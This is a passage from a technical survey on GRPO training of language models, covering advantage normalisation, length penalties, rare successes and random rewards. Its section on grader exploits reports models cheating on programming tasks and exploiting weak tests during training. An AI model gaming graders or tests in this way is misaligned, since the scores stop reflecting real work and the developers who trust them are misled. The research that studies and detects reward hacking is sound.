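When the lengths are close, the reward is nearly a straight line in length. The difference in reward is then $|g'|\,\Delta\ell$ and the standard deviation of the rewards is $|g'|\,\sigma_\ell$, where $\sigma_\ell$ is the standard deviation of the lengths. The slope $g'$ cancels:

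$$|A|=\frac{|g'|\,\Delta\ell}{2\,|g'|\,\sigma_\ell}=\frac{\Delta\ell}{2\sigma_\ell}.$$

The signal therefore does not fade as the penalty gets weaker or the lengths converge. The paper also concludes, mistakenly, that the advantage grows to infinity as $\sigma_\ell$ approaches zero. For two answers, $\sigma_\ell$ is always $\Delta\ell/2$, so the ratio is exactly 1 until the lengths are equal, when it drops to 0. The effect per token of length difference does grow without limit as the gap shrinks. A gap of ten tokens separates the advantages by 0.2 per token, and a gap of one token by 2. If wrong answers carry no length penalty, their rewards are equal and both advantages are zero.

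### Length penalties in training

To test this, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with groups of 16. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short, and wrong answers received a length term of weight $\beta$. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 and averaged 5,553 tokens. The table gives accuracy and average length.

| Weight on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
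|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 87.8%, 2,778 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

Every run with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, even when the term's weight was thirty times smaller than the bonus for correct answers. Across the paper's reward designs, all eight with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the six others. But the second run without the term collapsed on almost the same schedule as the run with a weight of 0.01. With only one run at each nonzero weight, the table alone is not enough to establish that the term caused the collapses.

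The experiment also doesn't match the proof. The formula printed for these three runs subtracts $\beta(1-\ell/L)$ from a wrong answer's reward, where $L$ is the maximum length, so a longer wrong answer loses less. If the code matched the formula, the reward favoured longer wrong answers, and something else shortened the answers. The run with the largest weight shortened its answers most slowly, which is consistent with the formula. Another design, which penalises every answer by $0.3\,\ell/L$, matches the proof and ended at 68.0% and 561 tokens.

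The bonus for correct answers is a plausible cause of the shortening. All-correct groups are tied on correctness too, so the bonus alone determines their advantages, and the division scales these up to full size. Such groups are also likely to be much more common than all-wrong ones in a model this accurate. Lee and colleagues accept part of this argument. They call correct-only bonuses necessary but insufficient, and attribute the second run's collapse to over-compressed correct answers.

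Their remedy, ACOER, applies no length term to wrong answers and adds two controls to the bonus. It measures length against a moving average of recent correct answers instead of a fixed maximum. It also raises the bonus's weight by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and cuts it by 5% when accuracy drops by more than two points. The model kept 88.4% accuracy on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than before training, although accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. This was a single run, so it does not show how often the controls prevent a collapse.

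*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also compared the two kinds of length reward, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Length reward | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| Correct answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| All answers | 60.2% | 4,658 |

Giving the length reward only to correct answers again worked better, but here rewarding wrong answers too left answers long instead of making them collapse. Han and colleagues explain that short wrong answers and long correct ones earned similar rewards, which weakened the incentive to shorten correct answers. The experiment supports the correct-only rule, but it doesn't test whether ties amplify a tiny penalty, because the length reward was about as large as the accuracy reward.

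In *Learning When to Stop*, Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025) trained a small Llama model that reasons by passing on its internal states instead of words. They penalized length with a weight of only 0.0001, and only in groups whose answers were all correct. Reasoning length fell by 53% while accuracy stayed at about 50%. In a second variant, length fell by 62% and accuracy dropped by 3.3 points. A weight this small could hardly have such an effect without division by the group's standard deviation, though they did not train a model without it to compare. A designer can therefore use this amplification deliberately to pursue a secondary goal only where the main one is already met.

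### Positive advantages for failures, negative ones for correct answers

Secondary terms can also grade failures by how bad they are. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge which of two solutions is correct. A right verdict earned 0.5 or 1, a wrong or undecided one −1, and a confidently wrong one −2. In one example, the group's mean reward was −1.125, as it would be with seven rewards of −1 and one of −2. A failed answer with a reward of −1 had an advantage of +0.125, so training made it more likely. In one batch from early in training, 18% of rollouts were failures with a positive advantage.

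Whether this is harmful depends on the grades. If −1 marks real progress over −2, moving probability from the worse failure to the milder one is useful. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training models for operations research, grades failures so that all-wrong groups still provide a gradient. It also tested three special treatments for groups that remained exactly tied, but kept standard GRPO. In the task used by Garg and colleagues, however, a milder failure may just be a more hedged verdict. A later section on abstention discusses this habit of hedging.

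Garg and colleagues replace the group mean with a baseline that never falls below the threshold for correctness, here 0. The failed answer in the example then gets −1 instead of +0.125. An answer with a reward of −2 is still pushed down twice as hard, so the milder failure continues to become more likely relative to the worse one. When every answer in a group is wrong, training now pushes them all down, as it does with a constant negative reward.

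For the model trained on coding, the new baseline lowered average accuracy on coding tasks from 67.1% to 65.5% but raised it on mathematics tasks from 60.2% to 61.7%. For the model trained on mathematics, it lowered accuracy on mathematics from 63.0% to 61.5% and raised it on coding only from 47.0% to 47.2%. The evidence that the baseline improves generalization is therefore weak.

Subtracting the mean can also give correct answers a negative advantage. In a later stage of the Metis-1.6 work, Vollmer gave correct answers a reward of 1 if they were no longer than the group's median correct answer and 0.5 if they were longer, and gave wrong answers 0. If a share $p$ of the group is correct and half of the correct answers get a reward of 1, the mean reward is $0.75p$. The longer correct answers then get a negative advantage when $0.5<0.75p$, which happens when more than two thirds of the group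 is correct.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Mean reward | Long correct answer minus mean |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.375 | +0.125 |
| 12 | 0.5625 | −0.0625 |
| 16 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

As prompts became easier, training therefore started to make valid solutions less likely because they were long. Accuracy on the science questions rose from 35.9% to 43.9% in the first 40 steps and fell back to 34.3% by step 78. On a competition mathematics test, it rose from 12.1% to 42.4% by step 50 and then fell to 24.2%. This test has only 33 problems, so that fall is a difference of six problems.

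Vollmer attributes the decline to the change of sign because the model had done well with short reasoning at step 40. But the typical science answer also shrank from 1,122 tokens to 676 between steps 40 and 78, and the run does not show which explanation is right. The algorithm is working correctly when the sign changes, because a long correct solution earns half the reward of a short one. Once most answers are correct, the way to raise the average reward is to produce fewer long ones.

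The fix was to set negative advantages to zero for correct answers. This stops training from directly penalizing long correct solutions, although reinforcing short ones still makes long ones less likely. Vollmer used the fix for later models but never retrained the reasoning model with it.

### Removing the division by the standard deviation

One way to stop the amplification is to leave out the division, as Dr. GRPO does. Another is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The table shows how each option affects the 800-token and 810-token answers, assuming a batch standard deviation of 0.4.

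| Treatment | Advantages |
|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | +1 and −1 |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | +0.00125 and −0.00125 |
| No division | +0.0005 and −0.0005 |
| No length term on wrong answers | 0 and 0 |

Leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation should help most where small differences in reward are mainly noise. In the experiments of *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), leaving it out improved results with a learned reward model and changed little with right-or-wrong mathematics rewards. That fits a calculation in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026). With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, the standard deviations of groups with both right and wrong answers differ by a factor of at most 1.51, so the division distorts little.

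The main drawback of not dividing by the standard deviation is the lower weight on hard questions mentioned earlier. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) writes the GRPO update for a group with right-or-wrong rewards as $\sigma\,\Delta s$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $\Delta s$ is the average log-probability gradient of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. Without the division, the factor $\sigma$ becomes $\sigma^2$. For the same $\Delta s$, this lowers the weight of a group with one success in eight from 66% to 44% of an evenly split group's weight, and that of a group with one success in 64 from 25% to 6%. Learning also becomes slow again wherever a reward model gives similar scores to answers that differ in quality.

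Dividing by the batch's standard deviation has the same effect on the balance between groups, since every group shares one divisor, but it keeps the overall step size steady when the scale of the rewards changes. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested it with a simple length penalty that gives zero reward to any answer over 4,000 tokens. This penalty doesn't increase gradually with length, so it creates no tiny differences to amplify, but it does create many exact ties. Early in training, all 16 answers earned zero on nearly half the prompts, mostly because they were too long. These tied groups don't push the model toward shorter answers. That push comes only from prompts where some answers fit within the limit, and it affects the other prompts through the shared weights. Later, about 40% of prompts were tied because every answer was correct.

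With ordinary GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as answers got shorter. With batch-level division, it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3% higher at a similar length. The full recipe, which also loosened the clipping and replaced tied groups, shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's answers by 69% on average while its AIME 2024 accuracy stayed at about 55%.

Dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation protects against amplification only while the batch contains enough real differences. Tied groups lower that standard deviation, so if half the groups are tied, the advantages in the other half grow by a factor of about 1.4. If every group is tied on correctness and only lengths differ, the standard deviation is as small as the length term, and the division restores the length penalty to full size. The division also doesn't change which answers fall below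 the mean. Vollmer's run was already using a batch-level scale when it began to lower the probability of long correct solutions.

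## When almost every attempt fails: the weight of a rare success

When every answer to a hard question fails, the GRPO group contributes no reward gradient. Once one answer earns a reward, the rewards in the group differ, and the update depends heavily on that answer.

### The advantage of a lone success

If one answer in a group of 16 is right, the earlier formula for groups with both right and wrong answers gives

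$$A_{\text{right}}=\sqrt{15}\approx 3.87,\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt{15}}\approx -0.26.$$

In an evenly split group, each right answer has an advantage of +1. The checker gives a right answer the same reward in both cases, but the lone success gets 3.87 times the weight. Without the division by the standard deviation, the two advantages are 0.94 and 0.5, so the lone success still counts almost twice as much. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that clipping hardly reduces this weight, because it acts on the probability ratio, not the advantage.

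The group's total update is about half as large as in an evenly split group with the same contrast between right and wrong answers, because it grows with the standard deviation of the rewards. But a single answer supplies all of the positive part. If that answer contains a detour or a mistaken step, the update reinforces that too, and no second success averages it out. At a success rate of 1%, 93% of the groups of 16 with any success have exactly one. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows formally that the update's signal-to-noise ratio improves with the number of successes in the group.

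A training run in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) may illustrate the problem. Under 2% of Qwen3-8B's rollouts on a set of programming tasks succeeded. Between steps 25 and 1,155 of GRPO, the log-probability per token rose by 0.020 for correct programs and by 0.066 for incorrect ones. The share of tasks solved in at least one of 64 attempts only rose from 21.2% to 21.4%. The paper attributes this to the scarcity of successes, although the incorrect programs also started with lower probabilities and had more room to rise. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO tended to raise the probability of correct answers that were already likely, but almost never raised the probability of the least likely ones. Giving a rare success a heavy weight therefore doesn't guarantee that the successful behaviour will become common.

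### The key and the hammer

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a puzzle world in which they could calculate how many successes a model needs. An obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. Normally the key opens the chest on 80% of tries and the hammer does nothing. In 5% of games the lock has changed, so that the key never works and the hammer does. Every failure produces the same message, so the player can't tell bad luck from a changed lock. After $k$ failures of the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

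$$\pi(k)=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.2^k}.$$

This gives 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If only one try remains, the hammer works with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$. Switching to the hammer is therefore better once $\pi$ exceeds 0.44, which happens after the second failure.

Small language models were trained from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player that switched with probability $\pi(k)$, so both the habits the models had absorbed and the best choice at every point were known. The models copied the player's hedging closely, giving the hammer a 22% probability after one failure and 56% after two.

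They then trained the models with a version of GRPO that has no KL penalty and does not divide by the standard deviation. Leaving the room in time earned a reward of 1, so a lone success in 16 attempts had an advantage of 0.94. Training lowered the probability of choosing the hammer to 10% after one failure, when the key is still the better choice, and raised it to 77% after two. If the lock changes in 30% of games, one failure is enough reason to switch, and training raised the hammer's probability after one failure from 67% to 84%. Although the key earned most of the rewards, training moved the models towards the better choice, whether that was the key or the hammer. On new problems, it closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the starting model and the optimal policy.

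The result was different when the switch was rare. The researchers replaced most of the original games with games by a player who tried the key four times before switching, which was too late to win under the time limit used in reinforcement learning. When the switch made up one in 23 of the decisions after two failures in the training games, 21 of 30 runs learned it, but none of 90 runs did when the rate was one in 232 or lower. In those 90 runs, the hammer's small probability fell by a quarter to a half. Some attempts with the key still won and others lost, so many groups had nonzero advantages, and reinforcing the key took probability away from the hammer.

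The models practised nine such pairs of obstacle and tool. Across 210 runs at different levels of rarity, the model learned to switch for none of the nine pairs in 138 runs, for all nine in 53, and for some in only 19. In the successful runs, the model had apparently learned a general rule of trying the other tool when the usual one fails. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching for that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points.

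### Counting successful groups

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would take off, meaning that they learned to switch for more than half of the nine pairs. The predictor is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. If the starting model does this with probability $q_i$ on problem $i$, each group has $N$ attempts and the run shows every problem $r$ times, the count is

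$$D=\sum_i r\,\big[1-(1-q_i)^N\big].$$

A curve fitted to 400 runs gives the probability of take-off as

$$P=1-\exp\!\big(-\exp(-5.75+3.47\log_{10}D)\big).$$

About 10 expected successful groups give a 10% chance, 35 give 50% and 80 give 90%. The researchers tested the count by varying the group size, the number of repetitions and the budget.

| How common the switch was | Training | Runs that took off |
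|---|---|---|
| 1 in 23 decisions | Groups of 4 or 16 | 9 of 10 for each size |
| 1 in 23 | Same number of attempts, groups of 64 | 3 of 10 |
| 1 in 23 | Same number of attempts, groups of 256 | 1 of 10 |
| 1 in 23 | Groups of 256, each problem shown eight times | 10 of 10 |
| 1 in 232 | Original budget | 0 of 30 |
| 1 in 232 | Four or eight times the budget | 15 of 20 |

With groups of 256, the original budget covers 400 problems, and the lock has changed in about 20 of them. The hammer can therefore succeed in at most about 20 groups, however many attempts each group contains. Showing each problem eight times raises this limit to about 160. For the rare switch with a larger budget, the count predicted that 15.1 of 20 runs would succeed, and 15 did.

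An earlier calculation showed that group size barely changes the expected step per rollout, but it covered only a single update from a fixed policy. Take-off depends on a sequence of updates in which each success makes the next more likely, and there are probably fewer chances for this when successes are bunched into a few groups.

Restarting wastes such progress. When the researchers split one budget into eight fresh starts, at least one run took off for three of ten seeds. When they used the whole budget for one continuous run, nine of ten seeds took off. Repeating problems helped more than the count predicted. With the same number of groups, six of ten runs took off when each problem appeared once, and all ten did when each appeared 64 times.

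Testing twelve changes to the recipe brought this comparison to 910 runs. The number of successful groups always predicted take-off better than the number of successful attempts or distinct problems, but the threshold changed. Dividing by the group's standard deviation raised it by about half, even though this gives a lone success more weight. The threshold of 35 successful groups is specific to this puzzle and recipe, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, did not play whole games reliably enough for the same test.

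### The zero-reward barrier and easier samples

If a run is too short to contain any success, the reward provides no signal to learn from. In the mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a success rate of exactly zero is an absorbing state, which training on that prompt can never leave. A softmax policy never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice whether training gets stuck depends on the number of attempts. A correct answer with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear in 100,000 attempts. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) notes that until one appears, performance on the prompt can improve only through weights it shares with easier prompts.

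Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested ways to train a model that earns no reward. The task was to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its branches. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced a correct answer, and four training methods all finished with a success rate of zero.

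| Method | What it adds | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Nothing | Every group was tied at zero |
| VinePPO | Scores each step by sampling continuations before and after it | All the continuations failed too |
| Progress rewards | Scores each step by how well another model can continue from it | Scores varied, but answers often degenerated into repetition |
| Best-of-N training | Aims for at least one success among several attempts | Penalties on failures became very large |

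The same four methods all solved graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, so faulty code is an unlikely explanation.

Changing the training data fixed the problem. When half the training graphs were medium-sized, with five branches of five nodes, plain Dr. GRPO learned to solve the large graphs too. A model trained on this mixture solved about 85% of the large graphs, and a model trained only on the medium-sized graphs solved about 65%. Much of the skill therefore transferred through the shared weights, as in the key-and-hammer runs.

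Other easy graphs did not help. When the easy graphs had two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When the branches had two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without backtracking. In both cases it solved the easy half of the data and none of the large graphs. Mixing all four kinds of graph worked, so the designer does not have to guess the right difficulty. The experiment covers one small model and one artificial task.

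*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides a theoretical counterpart, using a simplified transformer that must follow a chain of links to its end. If enough training examples start near the end, the transformer learns to do this in polynomial time with policy-gradient training. Without such examples, even exponentially long training leaves the policy almost unchanged.

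Partial credit is another way to make progress when almost every attempt fails. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a family of puzzles in an invented programming language, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed every test problem in 128 attempts. GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress. When they instead rewarded the share of test cases that a program passed, the model improved for about 100 steps, then levelled off with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. They then continued training that model with the all-or-nothing reward. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Partial credit worked because a program can pass some tests before any program passes them all, whereas VinePPO's step scores require at least some complete successes. The long plateau also shows that a very low success rate late in a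 run doesn't prove that the run has failed.

### Questions that improve slowly despite correct answers

A model may produce a few correct answers to a problem during training and still not learn to solve it reliably. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) examines mathematics problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. It defines a problem as unlearnable if training produced at least one correct rollout for it but the model still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable in all three training runs, 26% were learned in all three, and 24% received no reward in at least one run.

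Providing more successes did not close the gap between unlearnable and learnable problems. The researchers tried reusing stored correct answers so that every group of eight contained exactly one success, training on the unlearnable problems alone with groups of 64, and supervised training on correct solutions. Loosening the clipping and removing the KL penalty made no difference either. Training on easier subproblems, similar to the remedy in the graph study, hardly helped with the original problems, although the model learned the subproblems easily.

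Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of correct answers to unlearnable problems had little in common with those of other problems. Another language model also rated the reasoning behind these answers as worse. In one example, the model treated a three-dimensional region as a square, made several inconsistent calculations and still arrived at the correct volume of 32. The researchers conclude that the model represents these problems poorly and that reinforcement learning can't easily fix this.

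Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the training with the smallest of the three models and a shorter limit on answers. Performance on the problems labelled unlearnable did improve, by 4.2 percentage points per 100 steps, compared with 11.2 for the learnable ones and 38.0 for the easy ones. The label also depended heavily on how five runs were combined, with one method selecting 74 of the 292 candidates and another selecting 228. The gradient comparison was uneven too, because hard problems provide fewer correct answers to average. In the original comparison, gradients were 2.3 times as similar among easy problems as among unlearnable ones. Using equal numbers of correct answers reduced this ratio to 1.5.

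The slow learning is therefore real, but "unlearnable" overstates it. Ties explain only part of the delay. The slow problems contributed to an average of 2.1 updates per run and the learnable ones to 3.1, but 22% of the slow problems contributed to at least as many updates as the learnable average and still improved slowly. In the key-and-hammer world, successes on different obstacles added up because they all trained the same skill. If a problem's gradients share little with those of other problems, progress on it depends mainly on its own few successes.

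### Lucky guesses

A checker that reads only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound solution. Wang and colleagues, who studied this in GRPO, write the success rate as

$$p=p_r+(1-p_r)\,p_g,$$

where $p_r$ is the probability of reaching the right answer by reasoning and $p_g$ is the probability of hitting it in some other way. On a question with four options, $p_g$ is about 25%. If reasoning works 5% of the time, only 17% of the correct answers come from reasoning.

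*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) also lists small sets of possible answers as a natural source of unearned reward. Such sets are common even in tests without multiple choice. Wang and colleagues found that 24% of the answers in their mathematics training set were whole numbers from −10 to 10. A model that picked one of these 21 numbers at random would get exactly one right answer in 37% of groups of 16, and that guess would have the full advantage of 3.87. (Their estimate that random choice among the ten most common answers would score 20.6% is about ten times too high. That figure is the share of problems whose answer is one of the ten.)

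Over many samples, training favours whichever approach succeeds more often, so a rewarded guess does not always teach the model to guess. Suppose guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If reasoning succeeds 40% of the time, training favours reasoning, and the lucky guesses mostly add noise. If reasoning succeeds only 10% of the time, training favours guessing, which does increase the reward. The risk of teaching the model to guess is therefore greatest on questions where it cannot yet reason better than chance.

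Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance, which gives every correct answer the same advantage no matter how many others in its group are correct. It scales the penalties on wrong answers to balance the advantages of the correct ones. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct.

| Method | AQuA (multiple choice) | MATH-500 (open answers) | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.5% | 56.6% | 34.2% |
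| Dr. GRPO | 26.0% | 55.6% | 34.2% |
| DAPO | 36.2% | 55.4% | 36.3% |
| SignBalance | 35.4% | 53.6% | 36.6% |

SignBalance did better than GRPO on multiple-choice questions, as predicted. But Dr. GRPO also reduces the extra weight of a lone success, and it brought no gain. DAPO keeps GRPO's weights and nearly matched SignBalance. The results therefore do not establish that giving guesses too much weight limited GRPO's performance.

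### Exploits of the grader

Some tasks have no honest solution, such as a programming problem whose tests are wrong. With a secure grader, every attempt fails, so the group is tied. If the grader has a weakness, an attempt that exploits it may be the only one to earn a reward, and in a group of 16 its advantage is again 3.87. On a task that the model often solves honestly, the exploit would have a smaller advantage, and honest solutions would be reinforced alongside it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests to train models to exploit graders.

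Exploits also appear in ordinary training. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents, describes an early run in which exploits occurred in 12.3% of all attempts at one set of programming tasks but in 42.8% of the rewarded attempts. An attempt with an exploit was therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one without. The developers removed the leaks that made the exploits possible and protected the tests against tampering. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another model, warns that training can reinforce exploits, raising scores without improving performance on the task. Its developers screened their environments for weaknesses before training and audited the model's behaviour throughout.

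*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested finished models in text games with planted, detectable exploits, and varied the difficulty of three of the games. Across most of the five models and three games, models used exploits more often as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding the exploits reduced their use but did not eliminate it. These tests involved no training, but if models behave the same way during training, hard tasks will produce more exploits to reinforce and fewer honest successes to compete with them.

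In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked inside finished models for what precedes an exploit. They used stories about everyday tasks to extract a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes tasks going badly from tasks going well. When Qwen3.6-27B worked on impossible programming tasks, this pattern grew stronger over the ten turns before the model cheated. On one task, subtracting a moderate amount of the pattern lowered the cheating rate from 97% to 39%, and the model kept trying honest fixes for longer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was strong in failing runs whether or not the model cheated, so it does not predict exploits equally well in every model.

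## Random rewards: training on a signal that carries no information

Unlike a tied group, a group with random rewards nearly always changes the weights, in a random direction. In 2025, researchers raised a language model's score on a mathematics test by 21 points using simulated coin flips as the reward. Others have since offered competing explanations for the gain.

### Updates in a random direction

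For a fixed policy, random updates cancel on average, as shown earlier. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also derive their spread. With $G$ rollouts and fair-coin rewards, the covariance of GRPO's gradient estimate $\hat g$ on fresh samples is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat g)=\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,F(\theta;x).$$

$F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly a step in each parameter direction changes the probabilities of the policy's answers to prompt $x$. The model and the prompt determine which directions have large updates, and the coin flip determines the sign of each update.

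An average update of zero can still change average behaviour. Suppose a policy gives the answer 408 a probability $p$, controlled by one log-odds parameter, and a coin flip gives each sampled answer an advantage of +1 or −1. With a learning rate of $\alpha$, the log-odds change by zero on average, with a variance of $\alpha^2p(1-p)$. As in the earlier example with actions A and B, the mean probability still shifts slightly, here by about

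$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta p]\approx\tfrac12\,\alpha^2p^2(1-p)^2(1-2p).$$

If $p$ is 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a typical update moves the probability by about 0.6 percentage points, while the average drift is less than 0.01 points, towards 50% and away from the more likely answer. Updates shrink as the policy approaches certainty, so a run that gets close to 0% or 100% tends to stay there for a long time. Many runs can therefore end near certainty even though their average moves towards 50%.

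### Large gains for Qwen, little for other models

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the checker with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
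| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Only the coin flip is strictly random, since the other rewards all depend on what the model wrote. Giving a reward with probability 70%, 30% or even 0.1% produced gains of 15 to 20 points, at different speeds, while a probability of zero changed nothing. The 0.1% result is the most surprising because so few groups can contribute to training. With 16 rollouts for each of 128 prompts (settings that a later replication copied from this experiment), about 98% of groups are tied, and an average batch contains two groups with nonzero advantages.

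OLMo2-7B improved only with true rewards, and the Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random ones. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took more than 100 steps to start improving.

Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that training might have strengthened, and found that the larger Qwen model already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. It could not run the code, so it made up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Before this training, making the model begin with a sentence proposing to use Python raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points.

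This explains what may have changed in the Qwen model, but not why random rewards would push the model towards code more often than away from it.

### Does clipping supply the missing direction?

Even when rewards are random, clipping could push a model towards whatever it already tends to write. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping stops the upward push on a token once its probability has risen by a set limit, usually 20%. A token with a probability of 1% reaches that limit at 1.2%. A token at 90% can never reach it, because its probability would have to exceed 100%, so clipping cuts off more of the rare token's upward pushes.

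Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways, two of which limited each batch to one update. Over 650 steps, the runs without clipping showed no robust improvement. But those runs were unstable, and some with other random seeds reached high scores by chance. In a February 2026 revision, they present clipping as their explanation and add that such gains need not reflect improved capability.

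In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. When they repeated the experiment, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They prove that, with these settings, the ordinary update signal is on average at least 17 times as large as clipping's correction to it. But the correction could still matter over many updates. Random updates partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of the number of updates, whereas the effect of a consistent bias grows in proportion to that number. A consistent bias one seventeenth as large would equal the random sum after about 17², or 289, updates.

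Their training runs are more persuasive than the bound. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Mao and colleagues also found gains where clipping could not have helped. In 55 of their runs, no token crossed the clipping limit, yet five of the 15 runs with random rewards and groups of four improved by more than ten points. Clipping is therefore not necessary for a gain, although it may make one more likely in some setups.

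Clipping made entropy fall steadily, while entropy rose without it. For a policy that chooses between two answers, Chen and colleagues show that unclipped updates on random rewards raise entropy on average if the more likely answer has a probability above 82.4%, and lower it otherwise. Accuracy improved in some runs where entropy rose and in some where it fell. Clipping also kept training stable. Without it, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, then lost much of its accuracy when its gradients exploded around step 150.

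### Memorized test problems

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen's developers may have trained it on text that contained the test problems, and that random updates might then have made the answers easier to recall. According to Mao and colleagues' summary of the paper's main test, Qwen improved steadily on freshly generated arithmetic with true rewards but not with random or inverted ones.

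Good evidence suggests that Qwen had seen the problems. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 21.2% of questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains were also smaller on newer problems. Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than the true one changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' training data ended.

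In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity fell on MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text of questions and answers. In Llama, both rose. Copying internal activity at layers 18 to 20 from the trained Qwen model into the original one restored much of the accuracy gain, while the same operation did little in Llama. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers raised or lowered performance on the contaminated tests.

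This is stronger evidence of where the improvement arises than of memorization. Yan and colleagues classified questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion. Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, a test they treat as free of leaks, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest the model had learned to lay out its solutions better.

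Random rewards can also help on tests that the model has not seen. Wu and colleagues tested this on KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tests that require little prior knowledge, and two other collections of reasoning puzzles. The table gives accuracy before training and after training with each kind of reward.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: before, random, true | Llama-3.1-8B: before, random, true |
|---|---|---|
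| KOR-Bench, Operation | 27.2%, 53.6%, 82.4% | 60.4%, 69.2%, 76.0% |
| KOR-Bench, Counterfactual | 17.2%, 30.8%, 79.6% | 86.4%, 87.2%, 88.8% |
| KOR-Bench, Cipher | 4.8%, 3.6%, 20.4% | 8.4%, 4.4%, 11.6% |
| BBH | 45.2%, 32.7%, 62.7% | 38.6%, 32.1%, 49.1% |
| SynLogic | 1.5%, 10.2%, 42.6% | 0.8%, 0.0%, 21.0% |

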